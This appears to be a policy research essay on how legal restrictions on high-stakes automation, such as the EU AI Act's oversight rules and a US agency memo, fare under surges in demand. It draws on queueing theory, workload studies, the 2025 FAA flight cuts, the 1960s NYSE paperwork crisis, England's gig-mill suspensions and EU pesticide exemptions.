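# How restrictions on high-stakes automation hold up under crushing operational demand

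## Restrictions on automation and the pressures that test them

High-stakes automation means letting a machine make, or in effect make, a decision whose errors are grave or hard to reverse, such as refusing someone credit, detaining a suspect or firing on a target. A restriction is a rule that forbids a technology for a task, or allows it only under conditions such as human approval. Current examples include India's draft rules on AI in courts and the US directive on autonomous weapons. Such rules are fairly easy to follow while people using the permitted method can keep up with demand. They become harder to follow during a shortage, a backlog or a war, when the forbidden method starts to look like the only one fast enough.

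The words "in effect" matter in that definition because a machine can settle a question without formally deciding it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered such a case in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit information agency that calculates how likely a person is to meet future payments. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA itself grants no loans, but the German court that referred the case had said that lenders drew "strongly" on the score, so that a poor one led to refusal "in almost all cases". A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding of fact. The US government applies a similar test to its own agencies. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) classes an AI system as "high-impact" when its output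 is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the result.

### Four kinds of restriction

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has examples of the first three kinds below, and the American memo has an example of the fourth.

- An outright ban forbids the technology for the task. The German regulator's overview, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, includes certain individual risk assessments for law enforcement among the uses that the AI Act prohibits.
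- A human approval requirement obliges a person to authorise each decision before it takes effect. From December 2027, *Article 14* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, will forbid anyone to act on a remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it.
- A limit on purposes allows the technology for some ends and no others. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed aims, which in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 5* include preventing an imminent threat to life and finding suspects in sufficiently serious crimes.
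- Permission after special review makes each use wait for an examination. Under Memo 25-21, an agency must test a high-impact system, assess its likely effects, have an independent reviewer look over the assessment, and get the signature of an official who accepts the risk.

Most restrictions also allow for exemptions or suspensions. An exemption lets a named user or use depart from a rule that stays in force for everybody else, while a suspension is a period in which nobody enforces the rule. Article 14 already contains an exemption, under which its two-person check will not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. Caseloads at asylum offices can jump within months.

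The American memo goes further and allows waivers on grounds of operational pressure. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A bad enough backlog would seem to qualify. But the officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the White House budget office within 30 days, certify it again every year and, where the law permits, publish a summary. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the same officer certifies them.

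### How a surge bears on a restriction

A surge is demand that exceeds what the permitted methods can handle. It can result from more cases, fewer staff or less time for each decision. The permitted alternative is whatever method the restriction still allows, such as human review or a safer substitute for a banned product.

Hiring can relieve some forms of pressure but not others. In a hypothetical office, ten reviewers each work seven hours a day and need twenty minutes to review a case properly, so together they can decide 210 cases a day. If 420 cases arrive, each can get only ten minutes unless some wait. The same is true if 210 cases arrive but half the reviewers have left. Hiring more reviewers would fix either problem, but it would not help with a decision that must be made within one minute, because a proper review would still take twenty. The only remedies then are a faster method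 of review or fewer decisions that must be made so quickly.

When review time shrinks, human approval may become nominal, meaning that a person gives it without the time, information or power needed to refuse. The obvious defence is a workload cap, which limits how many cases one person may decide in a given time. A cap protects the time for each review but lets the queue grow. This is uncomfortable for whoever runs the office, because the public can see a queue more easily than a hurried approval.

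Operational demand strains some kinds of restriction more than others. An approval requirement takes human time on every case, so it comes under direct pressure as the number of cases rises. A ban takes no time per case, but the pressure to lift it grows with the value of the automation it rules out, which may rise suddenly in an emergency. When a restriction limits automation to listed purposes, people are tempted to interpret the list broadly.

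### Outcomes on paper and in practice

A restriction on automation can have any of five outcomes when demand surges. Suspending it may lead to any of them, depending on whether enforcement resumes and what people got used to in the meantime.

| Outcome | The written rule | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule survives the pressure | Unchanged | They obey it, and cases wait or go undone |
| Exemptions wear it away | In force, with a growing list of exceptions | They do more and more of the work outside it |
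| It survives on paper only | Unchanged | They ignore it, or comply in form alone |
| The authorities repeal it | Gone | They are free to use the forbidden method |
| The pressure eases | Unchanged | They obey it, because the permitted alternative improved or somebody cut demand |

In three of these outcomes, the text of the rule stays the same. Anyone who read only the statute would count all three as successes, including the one in which the rule no longer affects what anyone does. Whether a rule remains in law and whether it still determines what people do should therefore be assessed separately, using separate evidence.

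*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines drift as a substantial change in a policy's effects that occurs because circumstances change while its formal rules stay the same. One of its examples is an agency whose inspectors no longer keep pace with a growing population. The paper distinguishes drift from conversion, in which officials reinterpret an existing rule to serve new ends, and from layering, in which lawmakers add a new policy on top of the old one. All three can happen to a restriction during a surge in demand. A review requirement drifts when cases multiply but staff numbers don't. It undergoes conversion if managers decide that a glance counts as a review, and exemptions work much like layering. Galvin and Hacker add that drift is hard to see and hard to blame on anyone, which makes it attractive to people who don't want to be caught attacking a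 popular rule.

Human oversight is also harder to measure in practice than to require by law. *Article 14* requires overseers to be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and override the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Without such standards, an inspector can confirm little more than that an overseer exists and has the right training certificate.

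The formal record of the EU AI Act may reveal little about whether its restrictions hold. Its bans took effect on 2 February 2025. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement action over them, and responsibility for enforcement was split among many national bodies. The lack of announced action could mean that companies were obeying or that nobody was checking. The duties for high-risk systems, including those in *Article 14*, have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems in fields such as credit assessment and law enforcement. The industry federation Leaseurope gives the new date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

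A restriction can also shape practice without existing in law. Matthijs Maas mentions the mechanised sawmill in *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on technologies that people delayed or gave up. For centuries nobody in England pursued it, because people widely but wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed such mills.

### Choosing the cases

Few historical bans concern automated decisions, because until recently few machines could make one. The closest precedents are police facial recognition and the human role in launching nuclear weapons. More distant comparisons are cases in which somebody banned a useful but dangerous machine, weapon, pesticide or food and later wanted it badly. These cases can show how governments grant exemptions, whether a suspended rule comes back, and whether a substitute arrives in time. They are less useful for studying nominal approval because,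 for example, no official approves each spraying of a banned pesticide.

The choice of cases can decide a study's answer in advance. The classic demonstration is Geddes (1990), *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers' organisations, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the wider set it accounted for 7 per cent, and the slope was slightly negative, because the wider set included many slow-growing countries that also repressed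 labour and that earlier studies had left out.

Studying only restrictions that collapsed invites the same mistake. Each collapse will probably involve an emergency, an impatient industry and a convenient exemption clause, but these can be called causes only if the restrictions that held lacked them. The comparison therefore needs both restrictions that collapsed and restrictions that held, all under roughly the same sort of pressure.

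Choosing cases at random would not achieve this. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that completely random selection is likely to cause serious problems when the sample is very small. Half a dozen randomly chosen bans, for example, might all be failures. Deliberately choosing varied cases is safer, provided that nobody then uses the tally to estimate how often restrictions hold. The population that the cases represent also matters. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, treats the frame of comparison as crucial to judging whether a study is biased. For surges, the right frame is fairly narrow and includes only restrictions that somebody had a strong reason to break, because a rule that nobody was tempted to violate has not been tested.

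Even a careful choice of cases is limited to those that left a record, and a ban that collapses in wartime usually leaves more debates, headlines and memoirs than one that holds. Maas describes the same distortion in the history of weapons, where failures of arms control are well remembered and weapons that nobody built are obscure footnotes. He thinks his own survey may be an underestimate, since it can include only publicly documented cases. In a forum comment, he put his longlist at about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more study.

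Researchers have tried to correct for this by looking for cases of restraint, which creates its own bias. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching written work, and it collects only technologies that people did resist. Geddes's objection applies here too, except that the selected cases are successes instead of failures. Dramatic failures that everyone remembers and successes that enthusiasts sought out are not a sound basis for calculating what share of restrictions survive a surge.

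In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Yet the first challenge trial for a Covid vaccine took place only after several vaccines had won approval by the usual route. The ethical norms that review boards enforce had held through a pandemic. Korzekwa also gives the best reason for caution about this example, which is that it is unclear whether vaccine makers stood to gain much from the extra speed. Society was under enormous pressure, but the firms that would have had to run the trials may have felt less of it.

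### What a historical comparison can support

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists historical case comparison, along with modelling and simulation, among the tools for making policy when direct evidence is thin. Its usefulness depends on how well the cases match. Schneider and Vipond (2023) write about automation and employment in *The Past and Future of Work*, but their reasoning about precedents applies more widely. They argue that recent history is not always the better guide, because large changes are rare and the last few decades may contain none of the right size. An economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and modern statistical methods would still have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution. Older episodes are also complete, so one can follow a technology through its whole course or see whether a suspended rule returned, which may take decades to become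 clear.

A historical analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that many of them did not depend on the two technologies being similar. Some borrowed concepts such as deterrence, while others took warnings from failed schemes or used bold proposals from the 1940s to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. Differences can also be informative. Inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software, and scholars who noticed this turned their attention to the chips that AI runs on. Hatz cautions that history cannot show how the Cold War would have gone without a given treaty, that a single case proves little, and that the surviving records have biases.

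A case from the distant past can show what is possible when a surge in demand tests a restriction. If one ban outlasted a severe shortage, then urgent need does not always lead people to abandon rules. A case can also reveal a mechanism by which restrictions weaken, such as a temporary exemption that its users learn to renew. It cannot show how likely a particular AI rule is to last.

The comparison is probably weakest on detection. Korzekwa notes that an illegal nuclear plant would soon be noticed, whereas a data centre that trains an AI system may be hard to tell from one that updates a search engine. Individual decisions are even harder to check. A laboratory can find residues of a banned pesticide, but an official's signature doesn't show whether they spent twenty minutes on the file or accepted a machine's recommendation unread.

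## When cases arrive faster than people can decide them

An office that needs a person to decide each case comes under strain well before demand reaches its capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer who is idle on Monday morning cannot use that time on the six files that arrive together on Tuesday.

### Waiting time near full capacity

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a formula for the resulting delay. Its simplest model has a single server, here one reviewer. Let S be the average time the reviewer needs for a case, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. The average time W that a case spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is then, as Third Bit's *Sojourn Time* (2026) sets out:

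W = S / (1 − ρ)

On average, a new case has L cases ahead of it, each of which will take S, so W = S + L × S. L equals the arrival rate multiplied by W, the time each case stays. Since the arrival rate multiplied by S is ρ, the equation becomes W = S + ρW, which rearranges to W = S / (1 − ρ). W is therefore 5S at 80 per cent use and rises to 20S at 95 per cent, of which 19S is waiting.

If the ten reviewers in the earlier example each have 360 minutes a day for cases that need 30 minutes, together they can decide 120 cases a day. The formula applies to each reviewer if they keep separate queues. Waits are much shorter if they share one queue, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has cases waiting. The last column below uses the model's standard extension to several servers.

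| Share of capacity in use | Average time in the system, separate queues | Average time in the system, one shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 150 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 300 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 600 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 3,000 minutes | 319 minutes |

Sharing cases among reviewers postpones the problem, but the average time a case spends in the system still rises sharply as the reviewers approach full capacity. At 95 per cent use, ten reviewers receive 114 cases a day and the average time is 80 minutes. About five more cases a day raise use to 99 per cent and the average time to more than five hours.

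Lecture notes from Boston University (2003) and the National University of Singapore's *M/M/1 Model* list the single-server model's assumptions, which are fairly strict. Cases arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). The time per case follows an exponential distribution, so many cases are quick and a few take very long. The reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, any number of cases can wait, and arrivals do not exceed capacity. Real offices break most of these assumptions. Bursts of related cases make waits longer than the formula predicts, while more uniform handling times make them shorter. If every case took exactly 30 minutes, time in the queue would halve, though it would still grow without limit as ρ approached 1.

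The formula no longer applies above capacity, because the queue keeps growing. Suppose 1,200 cases a day reach the same office. If the reviewers spend 30 minutes on each case, they decide 120 a day and the other 1,080 join the backlog. If they decide every case, their 3,600 minutes allow 3 minutes for each.

Even a short surge on this scale would take a long time to clear. Five working days of it would leave 5,400 undecided cases, enough to occupy the office for 45 working days. If arrivals then fell back to 108 a day, or 90 per cent of capacity, the office could decide only twelve old cases a day and would need 450 working days, nearly two years, to clear them all.

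### What can give

Something has to change when arrivals exceed capacity by this much, and there are only a few candidates.

| What gives | In the example | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 reviewers instead of 10 | Whoever funds the office |
| Time per case | 3 minutes instead of 30 | People whose cases the reviewers get wrong |
| Cases admitted | The office accepts 120 a day and refuses 1,080 | People it turns away |
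| Order | The same 120 decisions a day, most urgent first | People whose cases stay at the back |
| The rule | A machine decides some or all of the cases | People harmed by the machine's errors |

Offices usually combine these. For example, doubling the staff and halving the time per case would raise capacity to 480 cases a day, which still leaves 720 undecided each day. Changing the order of cases doesn't increase the number decided, but it can prevent the worst harm if only a small share are urgent and someone can identify them with little effort.

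Cutting the time per case is the easiest choice for a manager because it needs no budget, announcement or rule change. If the time is cut far enough, approval becomes nominal, as in the American "robo-signing" scandal, when bank employees signed foreclosure papers without reading them. Limiting the number of cases requires the authority to turn some away. A conference has that authority and can cap submissions per author, but an emergency department mostly doesn't.

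### Reviewers under load

Patent examination offers a good test of whether people make worse decisions when hurried or just waste less time. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application and cuts them by 10 to 15 per cent with each step up the pay scale, so examiners at the top get about half as much time as those at the bottom. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through successive promotions. They found that as examiners' time shrank, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them.

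The data covered 1.4 million patent applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than those at grade 7. The two professors estimated that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

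Examiners under pressure lean towards granting because refusing takes more work. The office starts by presuming that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who wants to refuse it has to find a reason and write it up. Frakes and Wasserman put the average examination at 19 hours, and argue that an examiner with too little time may do only a limited search and let the application through. If applicants had to prove their case, haste would presumably lead to more refusals. Agreeing is also easier for someone who approves a machine's recommendations, because overruling the machine means redoing the analysis.

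The patent study has two weaknesses. Tracking individual examiners rules out the explanation that lenient people win promotion, but promoted examiners also have more experience and may have become better at recognising a sound application. The higher grant rate also doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Concluding that the additional patents are invalid requires assuming that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly. That seems reasonable given how steeply the time allowance falls, but the figure for doubled time is still a projection.

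The remedies Frakes and Wasserman propose match two rows of the table. They would give examiners more time and limit how often an applicant can refile for the same invention. They would also restructure the office's fees, because an office short of money currently has a financial reason to grant patents.

The queue formula treats S as fixed. Kc and Terwiesch (2009) tested that assumption in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, using records from a large American teaching hospital. The records covered about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and more than 17,000 requests to move a patient from one part of the building to another. The surgical unit might shorten a stay just by sending people home early, but porters have to complete every move, so they can save time only by working faster.

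Both groups worked faster when load rose. Porters cut half a minute from an average 13-minute trip when their load rose by 20 per cent. In the surgical unit, a 10 per cent rise in load was associated with stays about two days shorter, against an average of around two weeks. But the effect reversed when the high load lasted. A week at 1 per cent above the usual load lengthened the average surgical stay by almost six hours, or 2 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in overwork, meaning load above the expected level over a period, was associated with a 2 per cent rise in the likelihood of death. Early discharge was also associated with slightly higher mortality. These findings come from one hospital, and nobody assigned patients to busy and quiet weeks at random, so some of the link may be due to differences in which patients arrive when the unit is full.

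When an office is near capacity, small changes in working speed have a large effect on how long cases take. In the example with one reviewer at 95 per cent use, a case spends 600 minutes in the system on average. Working 3 per cent faster saves 54 seconds a case and cuts that average to about 370 minutes, while working 2 per cent slower adds 36 seconds a case and raises it to nearly 990. A manager who asks staff to work a little faster will therefore see the queue shrink at once, and may not connect the later slowdown with the request.

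A later hospital study, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found an N-shaped relationship between occupancy and length of stay. As hospitals filled, stays lengthened at first, shortened as staff worked harder, and lengthened again once staff could no longer compensate. The study estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals in the sample up to $138 million over 23 months. None of these studies involved anything like a tenfold surge. Quality suffered even when people had only somewhat less time than usual.

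### Cutting flights when controllers were short

In November 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose to reduce the number of flights that air traffic controllers had to handle. Controllers had been working without pay since 3 October because Congress had not agreed on funding and the government had shut down. As the weeks passed, more of them missed work, citing stress and the need for side jobs. Demand for flights had not risen, so the overload was due entirely to missing staff.

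The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut their daytime domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4 per cent on 7 November, with the cut rising in steps to 10 per cent a week later. A large airline risked a penalty of up to $75,000 for every flight above its limit. Understaffed control facilities could drop secondary services, such as support for practice approaches and parachute flights, and commercial space launches had to take place at night. The agency cited voluntary safety reports from October and signs of strain in its safety data.

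Near capacity, a cut of a few per cent in arrivals can greatly reduce delay. In the single-reviewer example at 95 per cent use, removing 6 per cent of arrivals cuts the average time in the system from 600 minutes to about 280. Airspace is far more complicated than a single queue, but the same steep rise in delay near capacity is a reason to expect modest cuts to help there too.

The cuts lasted ten days and never reached 10 per cent. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025) records that after the shutdown ended on 12 November, the agency held the reduction at 6 per cent, then lowered it to 3 per cent, and ended it on the morning of 17 November. Staffing triggers, the agency's term for times when a facility is short of controllers, had fallen from a record 81 on 8 November to one on 16 November, according to an FAA statement (2025). The return of the controllers explains that fall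 better than the cuts do, though the cuts reduced the workload of those on duty in the meantime.

Passengers and airlines bore most of the cost. *Delta took $200 million hit from longest government shutdown in history* (Yamat, 2025) reports that airlines cut more than 10,000 flights. Delta estimated that the whole shutdown cost it $200 million, including refunds and slow bookings, so the flight cuts account for only part of that. In *New Data Shows Huge Impact of the Government Shutdown on Airlines* (2025), the trade group Airlines for America (A4A) attributed 60 per cent of its members' staffing-related cancellations on 7–9 November to the order, so the shortage would have grounded many flights anyway. A4A also forecast a cost to the American economy of $285 million to $580 million a day, but it assumed a 10 per cent cut that never took effect.

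Controllers worked for weeks without wages and later received back pay. Yamat reports that only the 776 controllers and technicians with perfect attendance qualified for a bonus, while nearly 20,000 other workers did not.

The order preserved human control of the traffic, but it was an easy case in several respects. The FAA could decide how many flights entered the system and fine airlines that disobeyed, and everyone could expect the shortage to end when pay resumed. No machine was ready to take over from the controllers that week, so the agency did not have to decide against using one. Even so, the FAA acknowledged reports that some airlines had not complied.

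### Wall Street's closed Wednesdays

The paperwork crisis at the New York Stock Exchange lasted much longer. In the 1960s, brokers settled share trades by physically delivering paper certificates, and their clerks also had to track ownership, payments and dividends. The industry called a late delivery of shares a "fail". In 1965 the exchange forecast that trading would reach 9 to 11 million shares a day by 1975. Days of 15 million were already common by 1967, according to the *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

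The exchange began by shortening the trading day. It cut 90 minutes from nine sessions in August 1967 and closed at 2 p.m. for six weeks from late January 1968. Average daily volume during those six weeks was 24.5 per cent lower than at the start of the year, although Time (1968) attributed part of the drop to nervous investors. Normal hours returned in March, and trading soon broke records again. From 12 June 1968 the exchange and the other securities markets closed every Wednesday so that the clerks could catch up.

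The closures didn't reduce the year's trading. The New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971) records that 1968 had 12 per cent fewer trading hours than 1967 and 16 per cent more volume, which works out at nearly a third more shares per hour. William Jaenike, who worked at the American Stock Exchange at the time and later ran the industry's central depository, says in DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* that he thought the closures only pushed volume into the remaining days. An investor who could not trade on Wednesday could place the order on Thursday. The closures gave clerks a day without new trades but postponed demand, whereas the FAA's order removed some of it.

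The exchange did refuse some business outright, though only at firms in trouble. It stopped them from opening offices, hiring salespeople or advertising, and in extreme cases set quotas on the orders they could accept. At the height of the crisis, 47 firms were under these restrictions. The exchange also required brokers to close out old fails and hold more capital against those that remained.

Unsettled deliveries peaked at $4.13 billion at the end of 1968 and fell to $1.40 billion by the following August. Wednesday trading resumed on 2 January 1969, after a suspension of just under seven months, but the New York Stock Exchange did not restore its full trading day until May 1970.

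Customers waited for certificates and dividends, and some risked losing cash or shares when their brokers lost control of the records. Clerks worked nights and weekends. The Rand Corporation, in a simulation the SEC cites, estimated that fails cost brokers about $125 million a year. Rand suggested saving some of this by delivering to other brokers and large institutions before ordinary customers. The SEC objected that small investors had often paid already and that efficiency was supposed to serve them.

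Adding capacity also caused problems. The SEC found that hurriedly recruited, poorly trained clerks made more errors, and that some firms moved their records to computers without keeping the old ones until the new system worked, which added to the confusion when the machines malfunctioned. Trading then fell, and by April 1970 two-thirds of the exchange's member firms that dealt with the public were losing money on commissions, partly because they had spent heavily on staff and equipment for the boom. Over 1969 and 1970, 129 member firms closed, merged or sold themselves.

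The lasting change was the exchange's Central Certificate Service, which let brokers leave certificates in a vault while a computer recorded each transfer as a debit to one account and a credit to another. The service made its first deliveries, in four companies' shares, nine days after the Wednesday closures began. It had operational problems until August 1969, so it can't explain much of the fall in fails up to then. Extra staff, tighter rules and slightly slower trading probably did more. By the end of 1970, however, the service handled over 75 per cent of eligible deliveries between member firms, and it later became the Depository Trust Company. When volume passed its 1968 levels in early 1971, fails rose only modestly.

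The shorter hours gave the exchange the time it wanted to replace a manual process. In November 1967 it had already stopped another computer project to move people and money into the certificate service. No rule reserved the work for clerks. Brokers had been slow to automate because fixed commissions protected them from competition, according to the SEC Historical Society. Few people had a reason to defend carrying certificates around lower Manhattan by hand. An office that limits its caseload to protect human review has to use the time to invest in reviewers and better ways of reviewing. If it invests in automation instead, the limit will probably last only until the machine is ready.

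## Emergency exemptions and temporary suspensions

An office that can neither hire enough people nor turn cases away may ask for relief from the rule. Usually, a shock makes the rule hard to follow, and an authority grants a small, temporary exemption. The people who benefit buy equipment, sign contracts or forget how to work the old way, so they ask for a renewal when it expires. After several renewals the rule seems outdated, and the authority repeals it. Many exemptions end before that point.

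### The English woollen statutes

The closest parallel among historical bans on machinery comes from the English cloth trade. After weaving, workers raised the nap, the loose fibres on the surface of woollen cloth, and cropped it smooth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds (Binfield, *Writings of the Luddites*, 2004). A gig mill mechanised the raising with a drum that had rows of teasels slotted into its surface (Stroudwater Textile Trust, *Glossary of Terms*). Parliament outlawed gig mills in 1551–52, and other Tudor laws limited the number of looms in one building and required weavers to serve a seven-year apprenticeship. Because badly finished cloth is not a grave error, the case is more useful for studying how suspensions work than how people weigh danger.

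The same ban had very different effects in neighbouring counties. In Gloucestershire, the clothiers, who owned the wool and organised its manufacture, consistently ignored it (Tann, *Background To The Local Wool Industry*). They petitioned for regulation in recessions and disregarded it in good years. Haine (1976), in *The Last Days of the Cloth Trade Along the Painswick Stream*, mentions a gig mill at work there in 1688. In Wiltshire, local people enforced the ban. When a wealthy clothier named William Everett tried to set up a gig mill in 1767, a mob quickly destroyed it.

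Victoria County History's *Textile industries since 1550* (1959) traces the crisis to competition between Gloucestershire and Wiltshire. In the 1790s Gloucestershire clothiers began using gig mills on fine cloth, got a better finish and took trade from Wiltshire. Wiltshire clothiers copied them in the slump that followed the Peace of Amiens with France. In response, some of Wiltshire's clothworkers rioted in 1802 and others took legal action. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Henry Lascelles, a Yorkshire member of Parliament, later told the Commons that prosecutions under "obsolete statutes" had made a suspension necessary.

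Something similar had happened in 1576, when Parliament exempted Wiltshire, Gloucestershire and Somerset from the limits on looms after an informer went after several country clothiers for breaking them. Parliament granted the exemption because enforcement would have put people out of work. A rule that everyone ignores can stay on the books for a long time because it burdens nobody, and it is most at risk of being repealed or narrowed when somebody tries to enforce it.

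The clothiers of the three western counties wanted the old laws repealed, and Haine records that 78 of them contributed £20, £12 or £6 each to a campaign, according to the size of their businesses. Parliament instead suspended the laws in July 1803, at the end of the session, barring prosecutions under them for a year. Gloucestershire weavers later said they had not opposed the bill because they understood the clothiers to have given a "solemn pledge" to bring in a general revision early in the next session. No revision came, and according to the weavers' 1806 petition, in Hansard, the clothiers waited each year until the session was nearly over, said there was no time for a proper inquiry, and asked for another suspension.

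That is one side's account, but speeches by supporters of the suspension show how it kept being renewed. In the 1805 debate recorded in Hansard's *woollen manufactures petition*, the Duke of Montrose argued that letting the current act expire on 1 July would hurt the people it was meant to relieve. The Lord Chancellor disliked suspension bills in principle but was reassured by the promise of a general measure the following session. A year later Lord Grenville also disliked them but, according to Hansard, supported another twelve months to avoid a greater evil. By then a renewal needed less justification than the original suspension had. Hansard records that when a lawyer for some clothiers who objected to parts of the 1806 bill began to speak, a committee of the Lords stopped him. Earl Spencer's reason was that the bill merely continued an existing act.

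Two proposals might have broken the cycle. Peter Moore, who presented the clothworkers' petition in the Commons, wanted to forgive past breaches but allow prosecutions for new ones. According to Hansard, the Commons rejected his clause after Lord Temple objected that it would decide the whole question before the inquiry. But the suspension was also deciding the question, because it let clothiers install gig mills every year without risk. The Wiltshire firm J. & T. Clark had one by 1804. A lawyer for Yorkshire clothiers made the other proposal, asking the Lords to renew the suspension for six months instead of twelve so that Parliament would have to settle the matter that session. He did not persuade Lord Auckland, according to Hansard.

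Parliament repealed the statutes in June 1809, after two inquiries and six years of suspension.

Wartime demand does not fit the timing well as an explanation. The clothiers organised in 1802, when peace had cut orders for military cloth and, as Tann notes, left many weavers dependent on parish relief. War resumed two months before the first suspension, and trade revived. The best evidence of a labour shortage is in the economic history *The Industrial Revolution*, which reports claims that weavers' wages had doubled by 1803 while cloth prices rose 30 per cent. But it also says a scarcity of material was forcing the trade to contract, and more machines would not have produced more wool. The Victoria County History concludes that Wiltshire's slowness to mechanise does not seem to have hurt its prosperity during the war, which suggests the county could meet the surge without the machine.

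Growth in output mattered more as an argument. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) found that Yorkshire's output of broadcloth had risen 58 per cent, from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805. Factories made no more than 8,000 of the pieces produced in 1805. The committee gave machinery much of the credit for Britain's exports and called it a man's birthright to use his capital as he saw fit, so it was unlikely to revive a Tudor ban.

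The manufacturers' influence explains more, but they had asked for repeal several times before 1803 and failed, and not all the smaller ones wanted a change that would favour the rich. The quality of the work seems to have settled the matter for the committee. *The Industrial Revolution* says that once members believed a gig mill finished cloth at least as well as a person could, they had no interest in enforcing the ban. They reached this view even though nobody was sure that the new machines were the same as those the Tudors had outlawed.

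Practice did not change everywhere at once after Parliament repealed the statute, because angry neighbours had restrained the clothiers more effectively than the law and continued to do so. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, treats 1809 as the final defeat over gig mills, after which Yorkshire's croppers faced the wider spread of shearing frames, which mechanised their own work. The old ban had never covered those frames, but manufacturers had been slow to install them, partly because they feared retaliation. In 1812 the Luddites, bands of workers who smashed machines, showed that this fear was reasonable. In Wiltshire, the unrest of 1802 delayed the new machinery, and some finishing by hand survived after 1840.

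### Banned pesticides on sugar beet

Unlike the woollen suspension, which covered everyone, the exemptions that have gradually weakened the European Union's ban on neonicotinoids apply to particular crops and countries. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a plant's tissues, so coating the seed protects the growing crop, but they also harm bees. In 2018 the EU banned outdoor use of three of them (imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam) but still allowed growers to use them in permanent greenhouses.

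Article 53, the emergency clause in EU pesticide law, lets a national government authorise a product for up to 120 days, for limited and controlled use, if a danger to crops cannot be contained by any other reasonable means. Sugar beet growers had a strong case for such an authorisation because aphids carry virus yellows, a group of diseases that stunt the beet, and pesticide-coated seed had kept the aphids off for decades.

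Pesticide Action Network Europe (2023), a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorisations for EU-banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022 in *Banned pesticides still in use in the EU*. Nearly half were for neonicotinoids. The group is a party to the dispute, and its count does not show how much land growers treated or whether the permits were justified. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on such risks, reviewed 17 authorisations that eleven countries granted for sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. It found all of them justified, because growers lacked adequate alternatives or because pests might become resistant to the ones they had. Both findings can be true, since each permit may have been justified in its own year while the permits together made the banned use routine again.

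The European Commission had some power to intervene, and in 2020 it forbade Lithuania and Romania to repeat certain neonicotinoid authorisations. But a Belgian case brought the larger change. In 2018 Belgium authorised seed treatments with the banned substances for sugar beet and other crops. Pesticide Action Network Europe challenged the authorisations together with a Belgian environmental group and a beekeeper, and Belgium's highest administrative court asked the CJEU what Article 53 allowed.

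In January 2023, the CJEU held in Case C‑162/21 that a government cannot use Article 53 to authorise seed treatments, or the sowing of treated seed, when an EU regulation has expressly prohibited them. Article 53 lets governments make exceptions to the usual requirement that a product be authorised before sale. The court found no sign that lawmakers also meant it to override a specific ban, and it interpreted the clause in light of the law's aim of protecting health and the environment. The ruling stopped the neonicotinoid seed treatments when their authorisations came up for renewal, but left the emergency clause in place for other products.

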